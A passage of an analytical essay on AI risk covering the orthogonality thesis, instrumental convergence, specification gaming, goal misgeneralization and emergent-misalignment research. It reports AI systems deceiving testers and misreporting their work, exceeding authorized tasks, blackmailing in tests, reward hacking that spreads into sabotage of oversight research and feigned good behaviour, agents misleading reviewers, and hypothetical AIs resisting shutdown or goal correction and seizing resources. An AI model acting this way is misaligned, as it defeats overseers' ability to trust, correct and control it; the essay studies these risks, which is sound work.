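The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, but readers often take it to say more. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for conflating the claim that very few pairings of high intelligence and motive are impossible with the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to occur with any motive. Only the first claim has good arguments behind it, and it supports only the weak form of the Frankenstein objection. Bostrom himself notes that the thesis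 is about logical possibility and leaves open how easily anyone could give an AI a particular goal.

Stuart Armstrong's *Arguing orthogonality, published form* tries to bring the thesis closer to practice. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible, that people able to build human-level AI could build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. The argument covers only what builders could do if they tried, so we can't use it to predict what they will end up with.

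An optimist can therefore accept the thesis and still expect a good outcome. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, argues that we could probably do little about a superintelligence that formed the goal of wiping us out, but this does not mean progress in AI is likely to produce one. He thinks Bostrom conflates these two claims. Agar thinks such a superintelligence is unlikely, because machines will acquire the ability to act in the world gradually.

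Some critics go further and argue that intelligence and values are connected in practice, whatever is possible in principle. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that the two are absolutely separate. The paper argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible as an account of animals, but the values it describes are the organism's own needs, which wolves and parasites have too. The argument suggests that a mind has to care about something, but that need not include us.

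A hypothesis from the philosopher Peter Railton would help the optimist more. According to Dung, Railton suspects that a mind learns to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation together with other relevant features, so engineers could not easily remove the moral part without damaging general problem-solving. He cites evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Dung answers that this concerns moral ability, and that an AI could be the best moral reasoner in the world without wanting to do what it concludes it should.

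The answer may be slightly hasty, since "responding" to a moral consideration could mean acting on it. Dung says it would count against orthogonality if someone proved that an agent needs certain final goals to learn certain skills. Nothing in present methods suggests this. Engineers can train a sophisticated system to maximise almost any score they choose, and game-playing programs sometimes collect points by going round in circles endlessly instead of playing as intended. As Dung says, it is an open question whether the same freedom exists for the wide range of real tasks that a superintelligence would have to master.

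### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon criticize how others use the orthogonality thesis, though they do not dispute the thesis as Bostrom means it. They reconstruct the usual argument for a risk of human extinction from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They say that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. The argument is therefore invalid, because its main term changes meaning between the premises.

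Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If it means general intelligence, the premise about goals looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and revise them, and a mind superior to ours in virtually every field should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, the premise about control is hard to defend. Chess programs are already superhuman and threaten nobody, since they consider nothing beyond the board. To be dangerous, a program would have to consider its power supply, its opponents and its off switch. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can consider all this would not also consider whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that is supposed to be capable of thinking "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning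 at Go".

Häggström replies that the program could entertain both thoughts but would not necessarily accept them, because greater intelligence also makes a mind less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the program would accept that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer games won, the thought is false, and the program will be too intelligent to believe it. If it means more suffering in the world, the program may see that the thought is true but have no reason to care.

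The same difficulty affects reflection on goals. An AI needs a standard to decide whether protecting ecosystems is a better aim than making paperclips. Until it changes its mind, its standard is the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is usually a mistake. Bostrom had given this as a reason to expect agents to protect their final goals from change.

There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maker. If the paperclip maker adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. The paperclip maker agrees at once. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use such examples against a strong version of the thesis, on which almost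 any pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible with any environment. Their examples do not refute the weak version, on which almost every pairing is possible in some environment. The example gives the optimist little comfort, since the paperclip maker changes its goal for the sake of paperclips and not because it has seen that ecosystems are worth more.

Häggström concedes that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which would be impossible if the Tall Order were true. He concludes that the possibility that the Tall Order is true lowers the risk without removing it.

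His defence works best for an agent with a single, definite goal, and people are not obviously like that. Bostrom suggests that we let our values drift partly because we do not know exactly what they are. Language models, which learn from human argument, may resemble us in this respect more than they resemble the paperclip maker. If so, reflection could change an AI's aims, but not necessarily for the better. Häggström, following Armstrong's suggestion, describes a middle case in which reflection leads to any of several stable sets of goals, some good for people and some not, depending on where the AI began. The makers' choice of starting point would then still matter.

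Müller and Cannon concede at the end that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, though they would not call it a general superintelligence. The Frankenstein objection is compatible with that correction, because it depends only on a machine having wrong aims and great power. Such a machine could harm people even if it fell short of some fuller idea of intelligence.

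### Goodness that does not favour people

Even if all three steps held and the first AI were morally perfect, people might still fare badly. One candidate for the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. Häggström recounts Bostrom's discussion of this case in *Superintelligence* (2014). If hedonistic utilitarianism were correct, the AI would have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the AI would convert their matter too.

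Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI turns almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium but leaves the Milky Way to us. An AI that people could still influence might accept this compromise, but one guided only by moral truth would have to consider it a waste to leave us the galaxy.

Müller and Cannon think there are arguments in favour of human extinction, which might come about without harm to any living person, and they say that this would undermine the point of calling it a "risk". Dung adds that if extinction were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it. That may be right, but the optimist promised that life after the singularity would be far better for people, and the argument that greater intelligence brings goodness supports that promise only if morality happens to give people special protection.

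### Worthy successors

Some writers accept that machines may replace us but deny that this would be a disaster. The roboticist Hans Moravec called the machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected robots to pass through stages comparable to reptiles, mammals and primates and to reason like humans by about 2040. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or, seen another way, transformed itself into something new. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that people should prepare for the handover to AI and not fear it. Yampolskiy also mentions Hugo de Garis, who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings, and advocates of AI rights who regard giving our values to our mind children as a kind of forced assimilation.

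This view disputes how bad human extinction would be. It does not answer the claim that the first AI may be hostile, since someone can hold it while thinking extinction very likely. Moravec's phrase appeals to how parents feel about their children, whom they usually do not think it a tragedy to be outlived and surpassed by. But children do not normally kill their parents, and an AI that killed people against their will would wrong them even if what followed was magnificent.

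The word "worthy" also brings back the question the view seemed to avoid. A machine that felt nothing and tended a galaxy of paperclips would succeed humanity only in the sense of coming afterwards. Anyone who welcomes replacement by better minds therefore needs a reason to expect those minds to have better values or experiences, not just greater abilities. Orthogonality is as much a problem for them as for the ordinary optimist.

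### What current models show

A more capable model does not necessarily behave better than the last. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in the company's own tests, and in some of them it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back.

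Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had meanwhile improved at complex tasks and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is complete. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

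The more able of the two OpenAI models therefore behaved worse in these respects, which counts against any simple rule that conduct improves with ability. By contrast, Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a 2025 Anthropic test, and the company's later models, many of them more capable, have not done so in the same test. Neither comparison isolates the effect of intelligence, because Anthropic also changed how it trained the later models, and OpenAI may have changed something besides ability.

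A defender of the argument that intelligence leads to goodness has other reasons to be unpersuaded. The argument is about minds far beyond ours, and GPT-6.1 Astra is not one. Staying within instructions is also different from being good, since a wise agent might sometimes refuse or exceed its orders. Misreporting the work afterwards is harder to excuse. Today's language models can explain fluently why a contractor should not misreport work to a client, so their lapses look like a small example of knowing what is right without being motivated to do it. The defender can answer that the models only repeat moral language and do not yet understand it, and present evidence does not rule that out.

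OpenAI is trying to fix the problem itself rather than waiting for more intelligence to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will keep the same base model, look for the cause of the faults, and train it further, rewarding correct behaviour.

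## Can good aims be built into the first AI?

The main reply to the Frankenstein objection is that an AI's makers should give it good aims. If a machine neither inherits human hatreds nor becomes good by becoming more intelligent, its aims depend largely on what its makers put into it. With good aims, it would meet Good's condition of docility by design. OpenAI's plan to keep training GPT-6.1 Astra until it behaves well is a small instance of this approach.

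This reply addresses the claim that the first AI may have different aims from ours. Hardly anyone says that design could make this impossible, so the weak form of the objection still stands. But design might make it unlikely, which would answer the strong form. Designers have tried writing rules for good conduct, making good conduct the machine's own motive and, in current systems, having the machine learn it from people.

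### Fixed rules

Asimov's Three Laws are the best-known set of rules for robots. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the robot stories as thought experiments in engineering and examines whether the laws would work. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. The ranking is supposed to resolve conflicts between the laws, so a robot must refuse an order to kill someone but obey an order to let itself be dismantled. The engineers in Asimov's stories build the laws into the robot's brain so that it should never think of breaking one.

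The laws first appeared in "Runaround" (1942), a story in which they go wrong. A man on Mercury casually tells a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The manufacturer has strengthened the Third Law in this expensive model. The order draws the robot towards the pool and danger near the pool drives it back, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. It does not know that the men will die without the selenium. One of them has to risk his life in front of it to trigger the First Law.

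Other plots depend on how a robot interprets a word. A robot that has to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because it is much stronger than the person who gave the order. A mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and tells people what they want to hear. The word "human" causes more serious trouble. In one novel, the robots realise that the First Law protects only those the designers define as human. In another story, a robot tries to work out which people are fit to give it orders, and decides that its companion robot is a fitter human being than the rest.

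Asimov's stories are no guide to how often such rules would fail, because he needed plots and said the laws were just ambiguous enough to supply them. But the stories do show why such rules are hard to apply. As Clarke points out, a robot often cannot act without some risk to somebody, and has to judge how much risk is acceptable. In Asimov's first robot story, the robot knocks the breath out of a child while snatching her from the path of a tractor, which is plainly right. But a robot that can weigh harms this well already has most of what the laws were supposed to provide.

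Vinge objected instead that any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than rivals without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. The trade-off that OpenAI described for GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that such rules can make a machine less able. But Vinge's point is too sweeping, because buyers also want machines that do not damage their property, just as they want cars with brakes. Competition mainly threatens rules that protect people other than the buyer.

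### Motives instead of restraints

In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed making good conduct the AI's goal. He used the term "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, however capable they become. He ruled out any design that relied on the AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it might work very well for a while and then fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. On these assumptions, a rule the AI does not want is a poor safeguard, because the AI's makers would have to foresee every way around it.

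An AI with the right motive would not need instructions for every situation. Yudkowsky imagined a country where political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A traffic AI that shared this aim could choose a side based on the facts, which an AI with a fixed rule to keep right could not do. He also discussed a sceptic's story about an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It converts the whole solar system into computing equipment and kills everyone. Yudkowsky remarked that the story disturbs us only because we can all tell that the AI has behaved badly. If an AI fully understood the judgement we use to recognise this, and acted on it, its makers might not need to anticipate each such case.

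One objection is that a self-improving machine could rewrite its aims. Yudkowsky answered that it would judge any rewrite by its current aims, as the paperclip maker does. He later illustrated this with Gandhi, who does not want people to die and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them.

But the same reasoning applies to bad aims. It also assumes that the AI can foresee what each change to itself will do, but an AI could damage its aims by mistake while trying to preserve them.

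Yudkowsky expected programmers to make mistakes too, and wanted the AI to treat their statements as evidence of what they meant. If a programmer mistyped an instruction, the AI should consider how the error arose and discount it. This is better than literal obedience, but the makers would still have to get the AI to care about what they meant. He also had in mind a goal system that programmers could inspect, but a modern neural network has no line of code that specifies its aim.

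### Aims learned from people

Companies now rely largely on training. They start with a model that has learned to predict text, show people pairs of its answers, and ask which is better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues used an early version of this method to teach a simulated robot to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, without having to write a formula for a good backflip.

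A written constitution replaces many of those comparisons with principles in ordinary language. The model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, or to grade pairs of answers, and its makers train it on the results. People can inspect the principles, and changing one is easier than collecting thousands of new judgements.

Learning from people avoids much of the trouble with Asimov's laws, because a language model learns what "harm" and "firmly" mean from an enormous number of uses. But the training rewards whatever the judges approve of, and they can only judge what they see. In another of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball. Like Asimov's mind-reading robot, language models trained on approval tend to flatter users and agree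 with their mistakes, which researchers call sycophancy.

### When the objective leaves something out

Suppose a care home lets an AI divide ten hours of staff time a day between cleaning, which inspectors score, and keeping the residents company, which nobody measures. The AI aims for a high cleaning score, which rises by one point for each hour of cleaning. The value of a day to the residents is the hours of cleaning multiplied by the hours of company, so a day that lacks either one is worth nothing.

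| Hours of cleaning | Hours of company | Score the AI maximises | Worth to the residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If the home starts with two hours of cleaning, the AI does good at first by moving hours from company to cleaning. Once the hours are evenly split, each further hour it moves still raises its score but makes the residents worse off. The AI isn't hostile to company, but because every hour moved to cleaning raises the score, it continues until no hours are left for company. A manager watching the score would see steady improvement throughout.

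Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people value many features of the world, and more of any feature is better for them but uses up limited resources. The AI's objective includes only some of these features and rises with each one it includes. They show that if the AI's optimisation settles anywhere, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is the same as in the care home. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an included feature, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

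This need not be a disaster. If the law guaranteed residents four hours of company, the AI would stop at six hours of cleaning and four of company, which is worth 24 and beats the original 16. For the loss to be unlimited, meaning that people's welfare falls below any level one cares to name, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions:

- Pushing the world too far in any direction has to become either impossible or bad for people. In mathematical terms, the set of states that are feasible and at least as good as any chosen level must be compact (closed and bounded). This tends to hold when each extra unit of a good matters less, or costs more, the more of it there already is.
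- At least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough.

If company and cleaning were perfect substitutes, so that only the total hours mattered, every split would be equally good and the AI's choice would cause no loss. Where both conditions hold, the loss occurs regardless of which features the objective mentions or how the AI optimises it.

Their example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the designers put in the objective, optimising them eventually left the total of all four lower than at the start.

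The theorem assumes that the AI optimises a fixed objective without limit and that every omitted good competes for the same resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that dropping some of these assumptions can avert the loss. The AI could hold every omitted feature at its present level, though it is hard to tell a machine to leave alone things that nobody has listed. Or people could revise the objective periodically, each time targeting whatever would then add the most value for the resources it uses. This guarantees improvement if the AI does not waste resources, change the world too much between revisions, or hinder the revisions. Companies already do roughly this when they release a model, find its faults and retrain it. But an intelligence explosion could leave people too little time to revise the objective.

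*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the designer of an AI to someone drafting a contract, because neither can foresee everything. A man hired to carry boxes across a room will walk round a vase that his contract never mentions, because he knows what his employer would want and what people would think of him if he broke it. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people expect in such situations, so its makers need not list everything they care about, but it is still an open question whether training gives it the aim they intended.

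### When an aim fits only the training cases

An AI can acquire the wrong aim even if its makers reward exactly the right thing. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a simple video game. They rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran skilfully past the obstacles to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin.

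In every training level, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end required the same moves. The reward depended on the moves, so it favoured neither aim, and the network learned the easier one. The difference showed only in levels where the two aims required different moves. There, the program kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong aim.

The failure became much rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Varied training can therefore reduce the problem, but the designers have to think of varying the right feature. Some features may be hard to vary when training the first superhuman AI. Its makers can still check and correct its work during training, and they cannot safely give it real power over them to see what it does. An AI that aims to help people may therefore behave very much like one that aims to satisfy whoever is checking.

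### The case for expecting good aims

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, think training will usually produce the aims its designers want. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. They argue that parents, schools and governments shape people's conduct without direct access to their brains, and most people turn out fairly decent. The makers of an AI have more control, because they can read and change every number in its network and run copies of it through thousands of invented situations. Training also adjusts all those numbers together, each in the direction that improves performance, so they expect it to put any capacity taken up by a secret plot to better use.

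They also expect an AI to acquire good values early. Moral judgements appear in nearly all human writing, and even small children grasp many of them, so a language model should learn the basics well before it can carry out a dangerous plan. If it cares about people by the time it becomes powerful, it will want to stay that way, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about an AI rewriting itself.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), also by Belrose and Pope, addresses misgeneralised aims. Pessimists sometimes argue that an AI will probably end up with an unintended aim, because a great many aims would fit a good training record and only a few of them are what its designers intended. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything. The vast majority of rules that correctly sort a set of training photographs into cats and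 dogs would fail on new photographs. Yet trained networks usually sort new photographs correctly, because training does not pick a rule at random.

This is a good answer to the counting argument, but it removes a reason to expect bad aims without giving a reason to expect good ones. The CoinRun program shows that training sometimes favours the wrong aim in a network whose skills carry over well. The point about secret plots has a similar gap. Training removes whatever lowers the score, but an aim that departs from the intended one only in new circumstances need not lower the score during training. The argument about early values assumes that an AI that knows what is good will come to care about it. This is more plausible here than for a machine that merely discovers moral truths, because the makers reward the AI for acting on what it knows.

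### What a narrow lesson teaches

Researchers can test these expectations by training a model on one narrow kind of conduct and checking how it then behaves in other areas. Jan Betley and colleagues did this more or less by accident, in a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. On unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on eight selected questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned less from the code itself than from what it implied about someone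 who would provide it without warning.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ways to make money fast, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. Inside the models, the researchers found a pattern of activity that they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it improved the behaviour of the misaligned models. In their tests, training on only 200 harmless examples was enough to fully suppress the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code.

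Both sides can use these results. They show that a fairly small flaw in the training data can produce a broad, unintended fault. They also suggest that models store different kinds of goodness together, so teaching one might strengthen the rest. For roughly that reason, Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic, wrote on X in February 2025 that Betley's finding was possibly the best AI news of the year so far.

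Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, give reason to doubt that hope. They measured how close each test question was to the training examples inside the original model, before the harmful training. The further away a question was, the less the training spoiled the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and data. Changing the format of the data while keeping its meaning reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. They also compared the internal changes that different data produced, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77 in one model, but bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. If Li and colleagues are right, models have no single setting for good and evil that training could fix once and for all. Bad behaviour would then spread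 more predictably than it first seemed to, but good conduct might also carry over only to similar cases.

The size of the effect varies widely. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that 17 to 35 per cent of answers were misaligned after harmful training, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found rates of about 27 per cent for medical and sports data and 35 per cent for financial data. Most answers were therefore still acceptable. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found rates of 5.9 and 4.5 per cent with data that was merely odd (unusual tastes in art and lavatory humour). Such tests may therefore be picking up some behaviour that has little to do with wickedness.

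In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen sets of harmful data and scored each model from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001, and size made no clear difference. The two newest models were the least affected. This is only weak evidence that newer models are more resistant, because the researchers suspect that their training method barely reached the inner workings of the Qwen model, and they trained each combination of model and data only once. Deception increased in all eight models, though by a negligible amount in Qwen3.8-27B.

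### When cheating pays

Those experiments used deliberately chosen bad data. MacDiarmid and colleagues' Anthropic study of reward hacking, from November 2025, tested whether training that accidentally rewards cheating could have the same effect. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own production training that were open to such cheating. The cheating spread into wider misconduct. In one test, the model tried to sabotage research on detecting cheats in 12 per cent of attempts when it was supposed to be helping. In about half its responses to a simple question about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to seem well behaved. Ordinary safety training in conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent with tools.

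The most reliable remedy was a line in the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but it behaved much better elsewhere, presumably because cheating with permission no longer suggested that it had a bad character.

Outside researchers have partly confirmed this. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) of Redwood Research trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests that rewarded cheating. They averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would frame a colleague or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Runs that learned to cheat became clearly worse on these measures, but runs with the permissive instruction behaved about as well as models that had never cheated. However, Jose and Stastny note that another outside team, Golechha and colleagues, found no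 measurable benefit from such instructions. In the OpenAI experiments, Wang and colleagues saw no broad misalignment after training that rewarded cheating on real coding tasks, though the models deceived and sabotaged oversight more often.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the permissive idea beforehand, by training it on some 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as compatible with good conduct because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model took up this view and defended it under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs against their 0.25 to 0.36. Anthropic, by contrast, reported success in using documents to break the link between cheating and bad character. In a further experiment by Jose and Stastny, documents that linked cheating to particular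 ethical views did steer the model as intended, so the method may work better for creating an association than for removing one. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to check an AI's aims by asking about them, because the model professed the belief its makers wanted, sincerely or not, and the belief did not have the effect they expected.

### Machines that repair other machines

If training can go wrong in so many ways, makers will need to find and test repairs quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner report an attempt to have AI do this work. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking, and a small open model that exhibited each. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed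 training methods, tried each method on the small model for about half an hour and shared their results.

For each failure, the agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five public tests. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap each method closed between the untreated model and a perfect result. They combined these fractions using a geometric mean, so a method that failed completely on one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and did not let the agents copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents.

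The top method improved the model on the hidden test for all ten failures, and the gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one public test, the improvement did not carry over, which fits CoinRun's lesson about variety. The repairs were far from complete. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years in AI safety research. For each of the seven failures these ideas covered, the best automated method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, as the researchers say, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

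In the experiment closest to the problem of the first AI, a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using around 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's score in an automated audit to 65 per cent. The released version, with the full training, scored 72 per cent. If this kept working from one generation to the next, each AI could help give its successor good aims, much as I. J. Good imagined machines designing better machines.

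A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

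Anthropic acknowledges that the audits only approximate real misconduct, and that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. On the company's research blog, the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's own title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title is more accurate because the agents can only improve a score that someone already knows how to measure. Some faults may be too rare or too mild in today's models for anyone to have written a test, but could become dangerous in a more capable successor.

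## How wrong aims could lead to hostile conduct

An AI can have a wrong aim without hurting anyone. The CoinRun program, for example, ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin, and the only harm was a missed coin. The Frankenstein objection works only if an AI whose aims differ from ours also has some reason to act against us.

Few serious proponents now say that a superhuman AI would turn hostile out of hatred. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) found that nearly all careful accounts of the singularity reject the robot uprising seen in films and attribute the danger to indifference. The argument that conflict would arise therefore rests on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means.

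### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known early version of this argument is *The Basic AI Drives*, in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. When he presented the paper at a conference that March, he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). He predicted that, without very careful design, the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", resisting being switched off, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources.

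These conclusions follow from defining an intelligent system as one that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. A chess-playing robot can't play once it is switched off, so letting someone switch it off would be a very poor way to pursue its goal. More computing power and energy would help it play, and its goal includes no concern for whom it hurts in getting them. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) complains that his nine-year-old nephew can explain the point about self-protection to his friends, while very clever adults still dispute it.

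Müller and Cannon observed that real chess programs consider nothing beyond the board. Omohundro's prediction applies only to a system that also considers the wider world. No such system existed when he gave his talk, but a language model with access to email and a command line comes much closer to being one.

He also argued that AIs would come to fit his definition even if their makers had not built them to. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ever being better off by its own standards. More generally, a theorem from economics shows that an agent can be led into such losses if it does not act as if it were maximising some consistent measure of value. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such flaws in itself and remove them. Bostrom is less sure that the pressure to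 do so is strong. An agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker who could exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping a few of them, and saves the effort of sorting them out.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge like hunger. Nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because failing to would cause trouble that got in the way of whatever else they wanted.

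### Why different aims call for the same means

Continued operation is the simplest case. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do something to further it later if the agent still exists. This gives it a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own life. The reason is weak if the goal is short-term or if someone else would carry on the work. For example, an AI that expected its replacement to pursue the same goal just as well would lose little by being replaced.

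Bostrom thinks that keeping its final goals unchanged matters more to a software agent than survival does. Software can copy itself, so losing one copy may not matter, whereas a change of goal would affect everything the agent did afterwards. This part of the argument bears most directly on repairing an AI with the wrong goals, because the AI would have a reason to resist the very change its makers would want to make.

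An agent might still change its goals in some cases. It might adopt keeping promises as a goal, and let others verify this, so that they would be willing to deal with it. It might delete part of its goals if storing them used more resources than they were likely to be worth. People also sometimes change their goals knowingly, as when a couple who do not especially like children decide to have one and expect to love it. These exceptions offer little hope to a maker who wants to correct a mistake in an agent's goals.

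Energy, matter and computing power are useful for almost any goal because they can be turned into almost anything. Bostrom argues that even an AI with no one to impress and enough resources to run on could always use more, to think faster, last longer, or build backups and defences. An AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might still not stop once it had made them. It could count them again in case it had made a mistake, and then check the count. Each check would add less than the last, but the AI would keep checking as long as doing so had no downside and it had no better use for the resources.

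If gathering more resources has any downside that the AI cares about, the 33rd check may not be worth it. Bostrom expects the downside to become very small for a superintelligence without rivals, which could launch a single self-copying space probe and leave the rest to the probe's descendants. He accepts that agents without such technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may often do better not to gather more.

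### When taking beats trading

Agents that want the same things need not be enemies, since they can trade, as people do in markets. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, says that AIs will be motivated to take what others have "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The argument so far gives no reason why an AI would use any of these methods other than trade.

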